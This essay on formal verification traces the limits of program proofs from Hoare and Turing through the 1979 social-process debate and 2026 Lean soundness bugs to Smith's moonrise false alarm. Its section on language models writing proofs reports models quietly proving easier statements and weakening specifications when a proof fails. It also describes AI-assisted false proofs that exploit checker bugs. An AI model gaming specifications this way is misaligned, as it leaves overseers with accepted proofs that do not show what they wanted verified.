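# The gap between proving properties of code and guaranteeing outcomes in the world

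## What a proof about a program states

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program meets a written description of what it should do. Programmers more often test a program by running it on a number of cases and looking at the results. A proof covers every permitted input, including those nobody thought to test. The idea dates from the first years of electronic computers, and engineers have since applied it to compilers, operating systems and processor designs.

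A proof about a program connects the text of the program to the text of its *specification*, a formal statement of how the program's outputs must depend on its inputs. People who pay for a program usually care about a physical outcome, such as whether a tank of water stays below a certain temperature. Inferring that outcome from the specification requires assumptions about the computer and the world, and computer scientists and philosophers have argued for decades about how much a proof is worth when it rests on such assumptions.

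### A division program and its proof

The standard notation, the *Hoare triple*, comes from the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. It is written {A} C {B}, where C is a program and A and B are statements about its variables, called the *precondition* and the *postcondition*. The triple means that if A is true when C starts, then B is true when C finishes. Hoare's 1969 paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, works through a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. All the variables are whole numbers from zero up, and the sign := gives a variable a new value.

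```
r := x;  q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, r runs through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q climbs from 0 to 3, and indeed 17 = 2 + 5 × 3. That is a test of one case. The general claim is the triple

{true} C {x = r + y·q and r < y}

where the precondition "true" places no demand on the starting values.

Hoare proved it from the program's text, using a handful of rules. His rule for assignment works backwards. For a statement to hold after v := t, the same statement with t in place of v must hold before. So for x = r + y·q to hold after q := 0, x = r + y·0 must hold before it. For that to hold after r := x, x = x + y·0 must hold at the start, which it always does. The first line therefore makes x = r + y·q true for any x and y.

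The rule for loops needs an *invariant*, a statement that remains true after each pass through the loop. Here the invariant is again x = r + y·q. Suppose it holds and y ≤ r. The loop body subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so the right side becomes (r − y) + y·(q + 1), which equals r + y·q and is therefore still x. The loop can end only when r < y. If it ends, the invariant also still holds, so both halves of the postcondition are true for every x and y.

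If y = 0, the loop never ends, because 0 ≤ r is always true. The triple is still true, because it covers only runs that finish. It therefore states less than "this program divides correctly." Hoare himself listed among the deficiencies of his rules that they give no basis for proving that a program stops.

### From Turing's checker to Hoare's axioms

Alan Turing gave one of the first such proofs in June 1949, in a talk at the inauguration of the EDSAC, an early computer in Cambridge. He compared checking a program with checking a long sum. If only the grand total is written down, the checker must do the whole sum at once because of the carries, but if the column totals are written down too, the checker can take the columns one at a time. Turing proposed that programmers likewise write down assertions about the machine's state at marked points, so that a checker could verify each one separately.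 His example was a routine that computed the factorial n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) using only addition. To show that the routine ends, he also gave a quantity that decreases with every step.

*How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces Turing's text, in which he notes that the answer is right provided it is less than 2^40, a condition he had ignored. Since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion and 15! is about 1.3 trillion, the proof's conclusion first fails on the machine at n = 15. *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, by Filliâtre, rewrites the routine for Why3, a modern verification tool, and explicitly states the precondition (n is at least 0) and the postcondition (the result is n!). That version also omits the limit, because it uses mathematical integers, which have no largest member.

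At a congress in 1962 the American computer scientist John McCarthy set out the larger ambition. McCarthy, in *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* (reissued 1996), wanted programmers to stop debugging and instead prove that their programs meet their specifications, with a second program to check the proof. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, supplied a general method for flowcharts. He attached a proposition to each connection in the chart and required of each command that, if the proposition on the way in is true, the one on the way out is true as well. Induction on the number of commands then carries the guarantee from the entrance of the chart to its exit. Floyd credited the underlying ideas to Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis. (Perlis turns up again in 1979, as a co-author of the best-known attack on program proofs.)

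Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to ordinary program text. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, consider this the most important step, because a proof could now follow the structure of the program and because flowcharts cannot readily express things like procedures that call themselves.

### The machine as a premise

Hoare opened his paper by claiming that programming is an exact science, in that all the consequences of running a program in any given environment can in principle be found "from the text of the program itself" by deduction. The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this claim in 1988. The claim depends heavily on the words "in any given environment", as Hoare's treatment of arithmetic shows.

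Whether the one-line program m := n + 1 satisfies the postcondition m > n depends on the machine's arithmetic. In school arithmetic, this is a theorem. Hoare drew up addition tables for a toy machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and listed three things it might do with 3 + 1. It might stay at the maximum, which makes m equal to 3 and the postcondition false. It might wrap round to 0, which also makes the postcondition false. Or the operation might have no result, so the program never completes, and the triple holds because it applies only to runs that finish.

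Hoare proposed stating the chosen behaviour as an axiom and warning that the proved properties might not hold on a machine that violates it. He deliberately left such choices open. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled wanting axioms strong enough to let programmers write correct programs, yet weak enough to suit the very different hardware of the time. The division program benefits because its proof uses only laws of arithmetic that, according to Hoare, hold under all three treatments of overflow.

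A proof establishes that a program behaves as specified on any machine that satisfies the axioms. Hoare thought that deduction could extend to the compiler (the program that translates source text into machine instructions) and the logic of the circuits. Once all of these had proofs, people could predict a program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

McCarthy (1989), in the draft memo *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, gave a longer list of exceptions: the machine may fail, the manual may describe the machine wrongly, and the compiler or the program that checks the proofs may contain errors. The *trusted base* is the usual name for everything that must work as assumed for a proved result to hold of the real system. Designers try to keep it small. A *proof assistant* is software in which people or programs write formal proofs for step-by-step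 checking. The part of it that most needs trust is the *kernel*, a small piece of code that alone accepts or rejects a proof.

McCarthy addressed the worry that a verifier must itself be verified, as must whatever verifies it. He answered that a checker is a single program used by many people, so it is worth a great deal of human scrutiny, and that it can also be run on proofs about itself. He admitted that this does not settle the matter in principle, but he thought a bug was unlikely to take exactly the form needed to make a checker wrongly accept a proof of its own correctness. His argument is reasonable but probabilistic, so it does not prove that the checker is correct.

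His last item, a specification that fails to describe what the customer wanted, differs from the rest because it can leave the customer badly served even when every component works perfectly. Such a specification lacks *adequacy*, the fit between a formal statement and whatever it is meant to describe.

### Two deductions

McCarthy illustrated the difference with a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It receives requests to land, detects whether a runway is clear, and tells pilots to land, slow down or follow another aircraft. Whether it produces the right outputs for its inputs is a mathematical question about the program's text and its programming language. Whether the aeroplanes land safely also depends on the sensors, the radio link, the condition of the aircraft, whether pilots obey, and whether all planes use the system. McCarthy held that this question also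 becomes mathematical once somebody has a mathematical theory of pilots and aeroplanes. His logic was right, but the answer would be only as accurate as that theory.

*The Present State of Mathematical Theory of Computation* (1973), an earlier text among McCarthy's files, acknowledges that verification may need knowledge of the world outside the computer. It treats this as the exception, on the ground that for most programs all the desired properties are mathematical. That is fair for a sorting routine, but not for a program whose whole purpose is to act on something physical.

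Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who studied how engineers should write down what a system is for, gave the distinction its now standard form in papers of 1992 and 1997. Zave, in her own account of the work, puts the point strongly: requirements concern the environment and nothing else. With Carl Gunter and colleagues they went on to build a reference model with five parts. R is the requirement, what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification. W stands for the world assumptions, statements about sensors, actuators, people and physics. P is the program, and M the machine model, a mathematical description of the computer that runs it. Two deductions connect them, where ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left:

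P, M ⊢ S

S, W ⊢ R

The first is an ordinary correctness proof. Requirements engineers call the second a satisfaction argument, a term van Lamsweerde uses in *From Worlds to Machines* when he discusses Jackson's work. Chained together, the two yield R from P, M and W.

M and W are to the left of the sign in both lines, so they are premises, and nothing in either deduction supports them. The evidence for them comes from measurements, data sheets, inspections and experience. It can be strong or weak, and it can go out of date after the proof is finished. Adding assumptions to W is tempting because it makes R easier to prove, but a contradictory W would let one prove anything.

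Even the formal vocabulary depends on informal descriptions. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from the 1997 paper, defines a *designation* as an informal description of what a basic formal term refers to in the environment. For example, someone has to specify in ordinary language that the symbol *temp* refers to the temperature of the water at the top of the tank, not the bottom.

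### The water heater

A small example shows both deductions at work.

| Part | In the water heater |
|---|---|
| R, requirement | The water never exceeds 90 °C. |
| S, specification | When the reading is 80 or more, the program commands the heater off within 1 second. |
| W, world assumptions | The sensor errs by at most 2 degrees. The water warms by at most 1 degree a second. Residual heat adds at most 5 degrees once the heater is off. |
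| P, program | A loop that fetches the reading, compares it with 80 and sends a command. |
| M, machine model | Each pass through the loop takes at most half a second. |

P can be written as a Hoare triple for a single pass of the loop: whatever the state beforehand, if the fetched reading is 80 or more, the command afterwards is "off". Under M, a reading that arrives just after one fetch waits at most half a second for the next, and the command goes out within another half second. P and M together imply S. If another task on the same processor delays the loop, M is false, and the heater may miss its deadline even though the proof contains no mistake.

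Next come S and W. In the worst case the sensor reads 2 degrees low, so the reading reaches 80 only when the water is at 82. The command may take 1 second, during which the water warms by 1 degree, to 83. Residual heat then adds up to 5 degrees:

80 + 2 + 1 + 5 = 88

The ceiling is 88 °C, 2 degrees under the limit, and R follows.

The derivation is not quite complete. It relies on the unstated premises that the heater goes off when the command arrives and that the water was not too hot to begin with. It also needs S to mean that the heater stays off for as long as the reading is 80 or more, because a program that turned the heater off for an instant and then on again would satisfy S as worded. A proof checker would have stopped at each of these gaps, and exposing them is one of the best practical reasons for writing such arguments out formally. But a checker cannot find out whether the added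 premises are true of the tank in the cellar.

Suppose the sensor sticks at 20. The reading never reaches 80, so S never requires an off command, and the program complies with S. The heater stays on and the water boils. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a specification as the criterion of correctness and malfunction, and by that criterion this program has not malfunctioned. Both deductions remain valid. The false statement is in W, which limits the sensor's error to 2 degrees, but the error reaches 80 degrees when the water boils.

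An engineer can add a second sensor and change S so that a reading of 80 on either one turns the heater off. W then requires only the weaker assumption that at least one sensor is within 2 degrees of the true temperature at every moment, and the ceiling stays at 88 °C. One stuck sensor no longer matters, but limescale can coat both sensors in the same tank, and no proof about the program can establish how often that happens.

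The water heater's program has no representation of W, which exists only in the engineers' papers. A logic-based artificial general intelligence would have roughly the breadth of human competence. It would hold explicit sentences about the world in a *knowledge base* and choose its actions by deducing consequences from them. Those sentences already have the form of premises in a proof, so people might hope to read what the system assumes and prove, before switching it on, what it will and will not do.

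## The 1979 argument that program proofs lack a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that a program proof could never give anyone good reason to believe its conclusion. On their account, mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read its proof, argued about it and used the result. They thought nobody would do this for the proof of a program, so they concluded that program verification was "bound to fail".

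Nine of the eleven letters in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, printed that November, broadly supported the paper. A manager of business computing was grateful for its explanation of why he could do without proofs. According to Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on the theory of computing, the paper led to a cut in funding for program verification and put students off the field. Some ill feeling has lasted. Lipton (2019), in *A polemical overreach*, reported that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a collection of classics, a colleague thought it too polemical to include.

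The paper contains several arguments, and they have aged very differently.

### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

Errors in published proofs sometimes go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. De Millo and colleagues also described two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group produced another proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

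"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues that a theorem gains its credibility after its discoverer has finished the proof. Colleagues listen to the proof and referees read it. Readers restate the result in their own terms, generalize it and use it in their own proofs, and they trust it more if no contradiction turns up. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of his law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, and by 1979 mathematicians had more than fifty.

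A program proof does not go through this social process, because it is long without being deep. "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes it as a chain of simple substitutions that can run to dozens of pages even for a "puny" program. Nobody reads another person's verification for pleasure, and nobody has a practical reason to read it, since a proof about one program need not help with any other, so people can only take it on faith or ignore it.

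W. D. Maurer, who taught verification at George Washington University, sent the journal a point-by-point reply. "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" had said that anyone who ran into the hall to share a verification would become an outcast, and Maurer answered that he had done almost exactly that. A fellow expert could not work out why an eleven-line sorting program always stops. The program moves an index up and down a list of 100 numbers, swapping neighbours that are out of order, until the index reaches 100. A proof that it stops needs a whole number that never drops below zero and falls on every pass, like the decreasing quantity in Turing's 1949 proof. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting the pairs anywhere in the list that are out of order, and he turned round and drove back to tell his colleague.

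The expression that finally worked was 2U − I + 99. When the program finds two neighbours in order, I rises by 1 and the expression falls by 1. When it swaps two neighbours and steps back, U and I both fall by 1, so the expression changes by −2 + 1 = −1. Without the factor of 2, the two changes would cancel. After a swap at the start of the list, the program steps forward instead, so the expression falls by 3.

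De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that Maurer had supported their argument. He kept thinking about the program because it was short and interesting, and they doubted, surely rightly, that he would do the same for a report-writing routine deep inside a company's accounting software. Maurer conceded that nobody can really read a fully formal verification, but added that this is equally true of fully formal proofs in mathematics.

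Leslie Lamport, then at SRI International in California, objected to leaving the matter to readers. A theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, he wrote, and "a general election" cannot decide which. This is true, but the 1979 paper was about how people find out whether a theorem follows. Lamport's practical demand was more modest. He wanted the ACM, which published the journal, to stop printing programs without some argument that they work, of the kind mathematicians give one another. Such programs would then have had the human readers that program proofs lacked, according to the 1979 paper. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* in Communications of the ACM (1979), Lamport complained that everyone had mistaken this plea for a rebuttal. He also accused the 1979 paper of comparing sensible engineers with only the most naive advocates of verification, though he admitted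 that there had been quite a few of those.

### A kernel in place of readers

Maurer proposed trusting a program to check proofs that nobody will read. People once translated programs into machine instructions by hand, but they stopped reading the instructions after compilers took over. He expected verifiers to earn the same trust. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan took up the comparison in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009). Following Donald MacKenzie, they distinguished between certifying that a statement is true and explaining to people why it is true. A machine can certify a proof, which takes patience but no insight, and people can still explain it.

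By then mathematicians' own social process had struggled to check a major proof. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, depended on a large amount of computation. After three years the reviewers for the *Annals of Mathematics* believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly. Hales started a project to check it with proof assistants instead.

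In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), checking a proof is the same operation as checking the types in a program. A compiler rejects a function declared to return a number if it returns text. A proof assistant treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B, and the kernel applies a fixed list of rules to confirm that it does. The expression can come from a person, a search program or a language model, and the software that helped produce it can be full of errors, because the kernel will reject any wrong step for having the wrong type.

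This also makes length less of an obstacle. De Millo and colleagues had cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures, starting from set theory and elementary analysis, would take 2,000 pages. Asperti and colleagues answered that a checker can use lemmas as mathematicians do, checking each one once and then relying on its statement. By 2009 people had formally proved the four-colour theorem, along with other results that took between 30,000 and 75,000 lines each. Maurer had already calculated that a computer of his day, running a million instructions per second, could check the 1,907 pages of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* in under two hours.

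The kernel might be wrong, but it is small enough that other people can write a second one and compare. A June 2026 presentation by Lean (2026) lists independent kernels written in Rust and in Lean itself, besides the reference kernel in C++. A public test site runs such kernels on proofs they should reject. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, for instance, is a bogus proof of about 5,500 lines that relies on a recursion rule that lacks the induction hypothesis. It concludes "False", the statement that is never true. Anyone who gets a kernel to accept a proof of False can then prove every other statement.

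### False proofs that passed

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in 2016 that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. Carneiro (2016) quoted him in *Talk on Formal Verification* and added that people usually demonstrate a bug in a proof assistant by using it to prove a contradiction.

There were several such demonstrations in the summer of 2026. On 22 July the developers of Lean fixed a *soundness bug*, an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. An attacker could exploit the bug only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and anyone able to do that already had more direct ways to cheat.

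Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you halve a number when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and keep repeating this, you always reach 1. Mathematicians believe this but have not proved it. Kumar's disproof did not settle the question, because it exploited another bug in Lean's kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a small proof of False and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

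The false proof had also passed nanoda, one of the independent kernels written in Rust, although nanoda did not contain the same bug. Kumar had demonstrated that one proof can exploit a bug in the main kernel and an unrelated bug in the external checker (Lean 2026, notes of 28 July). A second checker is still excellent protection against accidents. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one flawed proof in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. But that calculation does not apply when somebody looks for a weakness in each and builds a single proof that exploits both. McCarthy's reassurance that a bug was unlikely to take exactly the form needed for a false proof to pass likewise holds only while nobody is searching for such a bug.

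Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a comment on the Collatz affair, mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems besides Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside Lean's kernel that put the blue ticks of a checked proof beside a fake one. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

A modified form of the 1979 argument still holds after these events. People do not need to read the proofs, but they do need to read the checker, try to break it, and fix it. In July 2026 they did so within days, in public, and partly with AI tools. This social process is much like the one the 1979 paper praised in mathematics, but it focuses on a small piece of software that thousands of proofs rely on.

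### From a wish to a specification

A perfect kernel would not help people turn their informal requirements into a formal program, a step that comes before any proof. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that this step is unavoidable and must itself be informal. They thought this self-evident and were dismayed to find it controversial.

Maurer agreed with them, and claimed that most verifiers had reached the same view at least two years earlier. He wrote that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but "we have no way of proving what users want". In his experience, errors in specifications usually outnumbered errors in programs. Richard Hill, who worked for the market research firm A.C. Nielsen in Lucerne, gave figures in his own letter. In a survey of 69 organizations, maintenance and enhancement took up 48 percent of annual staff time. Of that time, 40 percent went on enhancements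 for users and only 17 percent on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Hill concluded that ways to avoid wrong specifications were needed much more urgently than proofs. The figures are indirect evidence of wrong specifications, since users also ask for things they did not want at the outset.

Sorting a list has one of the simplest specifications, but it is still easy to get wrong. The obvious requirement is that no number in the output is larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is trivial because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The table below starts with this requirement and tightens it step by step. Each row gives a wrong output that its requirements still allow for the input [2, 1, 1].

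| What the specification demands | A wrong output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order. | [ ] |
| It is in order and as long as the input. | [0, 0, 0] |
| In addition, every value in the output occurs in the input. | [1, 1, 1] |
| In addition, every value in the input occurs in the output. | [1, 2, 2] |
| It is in order, and each value occurs exactly as often as in the input. | None: only [1, 1, 2] qualifies. |

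A kernel would correctly accept a valid proof for any of these rows. The last row requires the output to be what Paulson (2025), in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, calls a "sorted permutation" of the input. He would prove this property and rely on testing for the program's speed. Even this specification can leave out something the customer cares about. If a clinic uses the program to sort patients by surname, it may put three Smiths in any order, even though the clinic wanted them kept in order of arrival.

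Joshua Turner, of the insurer Penn Mutual Life, argued in 1979 that a machine-readable specification is itself a program, about as long as the one under test and just as liable to error. A proof would then show only that the two agree. This is an exaggeration for sorting, where the complete specification fits on one line and stays the same for every method, however intricate. Turner's description fits a payroll much better. De Millo and colleagues cited the French national railways, whose payroll involved more than 3,000 pay rates.

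### Two texts with the same mistake

Checking one text against another is most informative when different people wrote them. De Millo and colleagues went further and claimed that a proof has value only if program and specification "are independently derived". Real projects rarely meet this condition, because when a program fails, programmers change it in light of the specification or change the specification in light of the failure.

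Suppose a programmer believes that sorting includes removing duplicates. She writes a specification that requires the output to be strictly increasing and contain the same set of values as the input, then writes a program that turns [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2]. She proves that the program meets the specification, but if the numbers are payments, the program has lost one. A colleague who wrote the specification separately would probably have kept the duplicates, and trying to prove that her program met that specification would have exposed the disagreement.

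Maurer replied only that the formal and the informal check are both necessary, which does not answer the worry that the specification and the program may share a mistake. But "only if" is too strong, because a proof can catch some mistakes even when the same programmer wrote both. If her loop accidentally stops one element early, the proof fails. But the proof will not catch a misunderstanding that she wrote into both the specification and the program.

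Some verification methods deliberately give up the independence of program and specification. Asperti and colleagues describe how a proof assistant can take a constructive proof that every list has a sorted version and extract a sorting program from it. The program then necessarily matches the specification, including any misunderstanding the specification contains.

### The message "VERIFIED"

De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line input/output package to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that the result for a real program would always be "NOT VERIFIED", because any sufficiently large and complex human artifact is imperfect.

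The prediction was wrong. Verified systems in real use include the compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4. Klein announced the finished seL4 proof in *Correct OS kernel?*. Maurer's forecast has held up better. He expected programmers to work on a proof interactively with the machine, and the result to list the assumptions along with the verdict.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" also gave a theoretical reason for doubting program verification. It cited Albert Meyer's calculation that a computer able to decide the truth of every formula of up to a thousand bits in a certain simple theory would fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of a proton. Maurer answered that being unable to decide every case doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular one. Asperti and colleagues added that long programs are formal texts too, and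 that people manage to write them and they work most of the time, so there must be ways to keep very long formal texts under control.

A better reason was that proofs of small algorithms would not scale up. An algorithm has a short specification that stays the same for decades, whereas the specification of a billing system is enormous and changes daily. The authors also saw no reason why a big proof should be the sum of small ones, or why a proof should survive a change of one line. On this Maurer had the better of the argument. A program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and a change to one subroutine leaves the other proofs standing as long as it still meets its own specification. (He made an exception for some ways of passing data between subroutines, which could make them interfere with each other.)

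His answer did not address the point about specifications. A compiler has to conform to a language definition, but hardly anyone could write a complete specification for a payroll system. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had remarked that nobody had ever verified a business program that prints real cheques. Maurer offered to verify a two-page program for about $10,000, a price he admitted was not worth paying, and he declined responsibility for errors in the language manual.

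De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also worried about what would happen if verification succeeded. They described a *Titanic effect*, in which people who are convinced that a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so that when it does fail, the failure is massive. Their example was Euclid, a programming language designed for verification, whose designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they reasoned that verified programs should not have any.

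Maurer objected that a verified program comes with a precondition stating its limits, and that the program can test whether an input falls within them. This works when the limits concern the input, but the water heater's program cannot test whether its only sensor is measuring the tank correctly. An owner who took the proof for a guarantee about the water might leave out a thermal fuse to save money, though the fuse is the one part that would still cut the power when the sensor sticks. Euclid alone is weak evidence that engineers in general reason this way, and a proof does not require anyone to leave out the fuse.

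### When a language model writes the proof

Language models now do much of the tedious work that De Millo and colleagues described. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026) describes a proof by engineers at a company that develops blockchain software. They proved in Rocq that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees when it is executed. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025. The company now estimates that AI agents could do more than 95 percent of the work and bring the time below one week, but nobody has measured this. The theorem is also about a model of the software, so somebody still has to check that the code matches the model.

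The best systems rarely fail to prove statements that people supply. Logical Intelligence reports that its prover Aleph scores 99.4 percent on PutnamBench, a benchmark of such statements drawn from a university mathematics competition. The quality of a specification is much harder to score, because no proof-checking kernel can verify that a formal text matches what people intended.

One experiment asked language models to write the statements from MiniF2F, another set of competition problems, in Rocq. The models failed on only 10, or 2 percent. An expert compared 50 of the results with existing Lean versions and reported 6 discrepancies, but all 6 turned out to be correct renderings too. Unlike a customer's wishes for a payroll system, however, competition problems are short and exact, and these already had trusted formal versions for comparison.

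In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warned a system safety mailing list about a worse kind of error. A model sometimes proves an easier statement than the one it should prove, without showing that the two are equivalent, and sometimes they are not. The kernel accepts the proof because it is a valid proof of the easier statement.

A translation of the compression library zlib shows both how far this work has come and how much a single theorem can leave out. Leonardo de Moura, the original developer of Lean, reports that a general-purpose AI converted the library from C to Lean, passed the test suite and proved the code correct. In simplified notation the theorem is

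decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and for all data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte. This is a substantial result about intricate code. As a specification of a compression library, though, it is weak on its own. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it, together with a "decompressor" that did the same. The theorem is also silent about any file that the matching compressor did not produce, such as a damaged one or one that an attacker has crafted.

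kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested a verified zlib in Lean by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs in the hope of breaking it. The fuzzing turned up a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit, in Lean's runtime. This is C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on, so it belongs to the trusted base. There was a further bug that allowed a denial-of-service attack, and the post put it down to a missing specification. In the online discussion opened by bumbledraven (2026), in *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, one commenter complained that the title was misleading, because neither bug was in the proven code. The complaint is fair to the proof, but it would be little comfort to someone whose server had crashed.

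The argument about independence is therefore stronger now than in 1979, at least when one model writes the program, the specification and the proof. If the model misunderstands the task, all three are likely to contain the same mistake. When a proof fails, the model can also weaken the specification, which is often less work than repairing the program. An agent can do this hundreds of times overnight. Programmers in 1979 also changed their specifications after failures, but slowly enough that colleagues had a chance to notice.

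People can restore the independence without reading the proof. They can write the specification themselves, or have someone else write it, and forbid the model to change it. They can also test whether it rejects wrong outputs, as in the sorting table. This is easiest when the specification is short. According to Trail of Bits, the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody is going to read those lines. But the theorem is only that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and any mathematician can confirm in a minute that a formal statement expresses it. A specification of several hundred pages is much harder to check, because that takes the same long, dull reading that the 1979 paper said nobody would do.

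## 1985: a correct program can rest on a wrong model of the world

People can specify exactly what they want, prove that a program does it, and still get a bad result because they were mistaken about the world. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued this in the summer of 1985 at a physicians' symposium in Budapest on unintentional nuclear war. The United States was then planning a missile shield that would need an estimated 10 million lines of code, and its Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on program verification. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that even proving all such programs correct should not reassure people. His main example was a false alarm set off by the moon.

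### The moonrise of 5 October 1960

On that day the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland signalled a large Soviet missile attack. It had picked up echoes from the rising moon. According to Smith, the officers who assessed the threat doubted the warning because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith took the story from a 1972 book by Edmund Berkeley, who relied on newspaper reports printed two months after the event.

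Other sources support the core of the story. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, also describes a false warning in 1960 from "echoes from the moon". It holds excerpts on the October alarm from *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses that was once classified Top Secret. The system was new. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, Thule reached its initial capability on 1 October, four days before the alarm, and became "manually operable" only on 31 December. Accounts differ on how people reacted. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the stated certainty of the warning as 99.9 percent and notes that some accounts have the officers calmly checking the system while others mention "a sense of panic".

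The designers had thought about false alarms. Ray quotes a November 1957 requirement that the system reject those caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, which did not cover the moon. The moon is about 80 times as far away as the search radars' intended range of 2,500 nautical miles, which may be why nobody considered it. The plans included a tracking radar to reduce false alarms, but a spending limit had delayed it, and construction at Thule began only that October. Wright reports that once engineers knew the moon was the cause, they had a reliable fix within a few weeks.

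### What a proof leaves out

Smith started by noting that people who build a program first settle on a model of the problem, which picks out a few features of the world and ignores the rest. A program that controls a drug dose might take account of the patient's weight but not her taste in music. Some traffic lights rely on metal detectors under the road, which can miss a bicycle because it contains too little iron. Designers have to leave things out, because nobody could compute or think if they had to include everything.

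Programmers then write both the specification and the program in the terms of the model. A correctness proof shows that the two agree, so Smith wanted computer scientists to call it a proof of "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". Model theory, a branch of logic, deals with how descriptions fit models, but Smith claimed that nobody had a theory of how models fit the world. Yet the program acts in the world, and the drug goes into an actual patient, who has all the properties that the designers ignored.

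He separated this problem from the difficulty of writing down what one wants. Suppose a specification asks for two numbers whose product is 14. A program that returns 1 and 14 meets it, and if the programmer rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14. More careful wording fixes that, but it would not have helped at Thule, because the designers would have based the specification on a model of the world that left out the moon.

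Smith also asked his audience to imagine a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 °C, use at most 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. The contract would allow a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator would also violate the contract if the customer ran a toaster inside it. Excluding the toaster would require assumptions about how people use refrigerators, and nobody can list them all.

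Simulation does not escape the problem, Smith argued, because programmers build simulations from models too. Nor do people. All reasoning uses partial models, so he was as uneasy about an officer with a few seconds to decide on a nuclear launch as about a computer. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. The argument extends to a logic-based agent: if the moon is missing from its knowledge base, the agent can reason validly to a false alarm. (The logician Jon Barwise took up Smith's argument in the dispute over Fetzer's paper.)

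Even without such a theory, people can gather evidence about whether a model is accurate. Smith mentioned an industrial robot that uses cameras or force sensors to check whether its claw has closed on a wheel. Checks like this can show that a model is wrong, and many successes give people good reason to rely on it, but they don't prove that it is right.

### How much Ladkin's reply removes

In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld who also analysed air accidents, objected that Smith had generalized from one kind of system. Ladkin reserved the word "model" for a stand-in, such as a tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel. A stand-in has its own size and weight, which differ from those of the real thing, but a description need not differ from its subject in this way. Ladkin argued that the statement "my jacket is red" can be true without mentioning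 the pockets. When the task is purely mathematical, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, the requirement is itself mathematics, and a proof can cover everything except the hardware.

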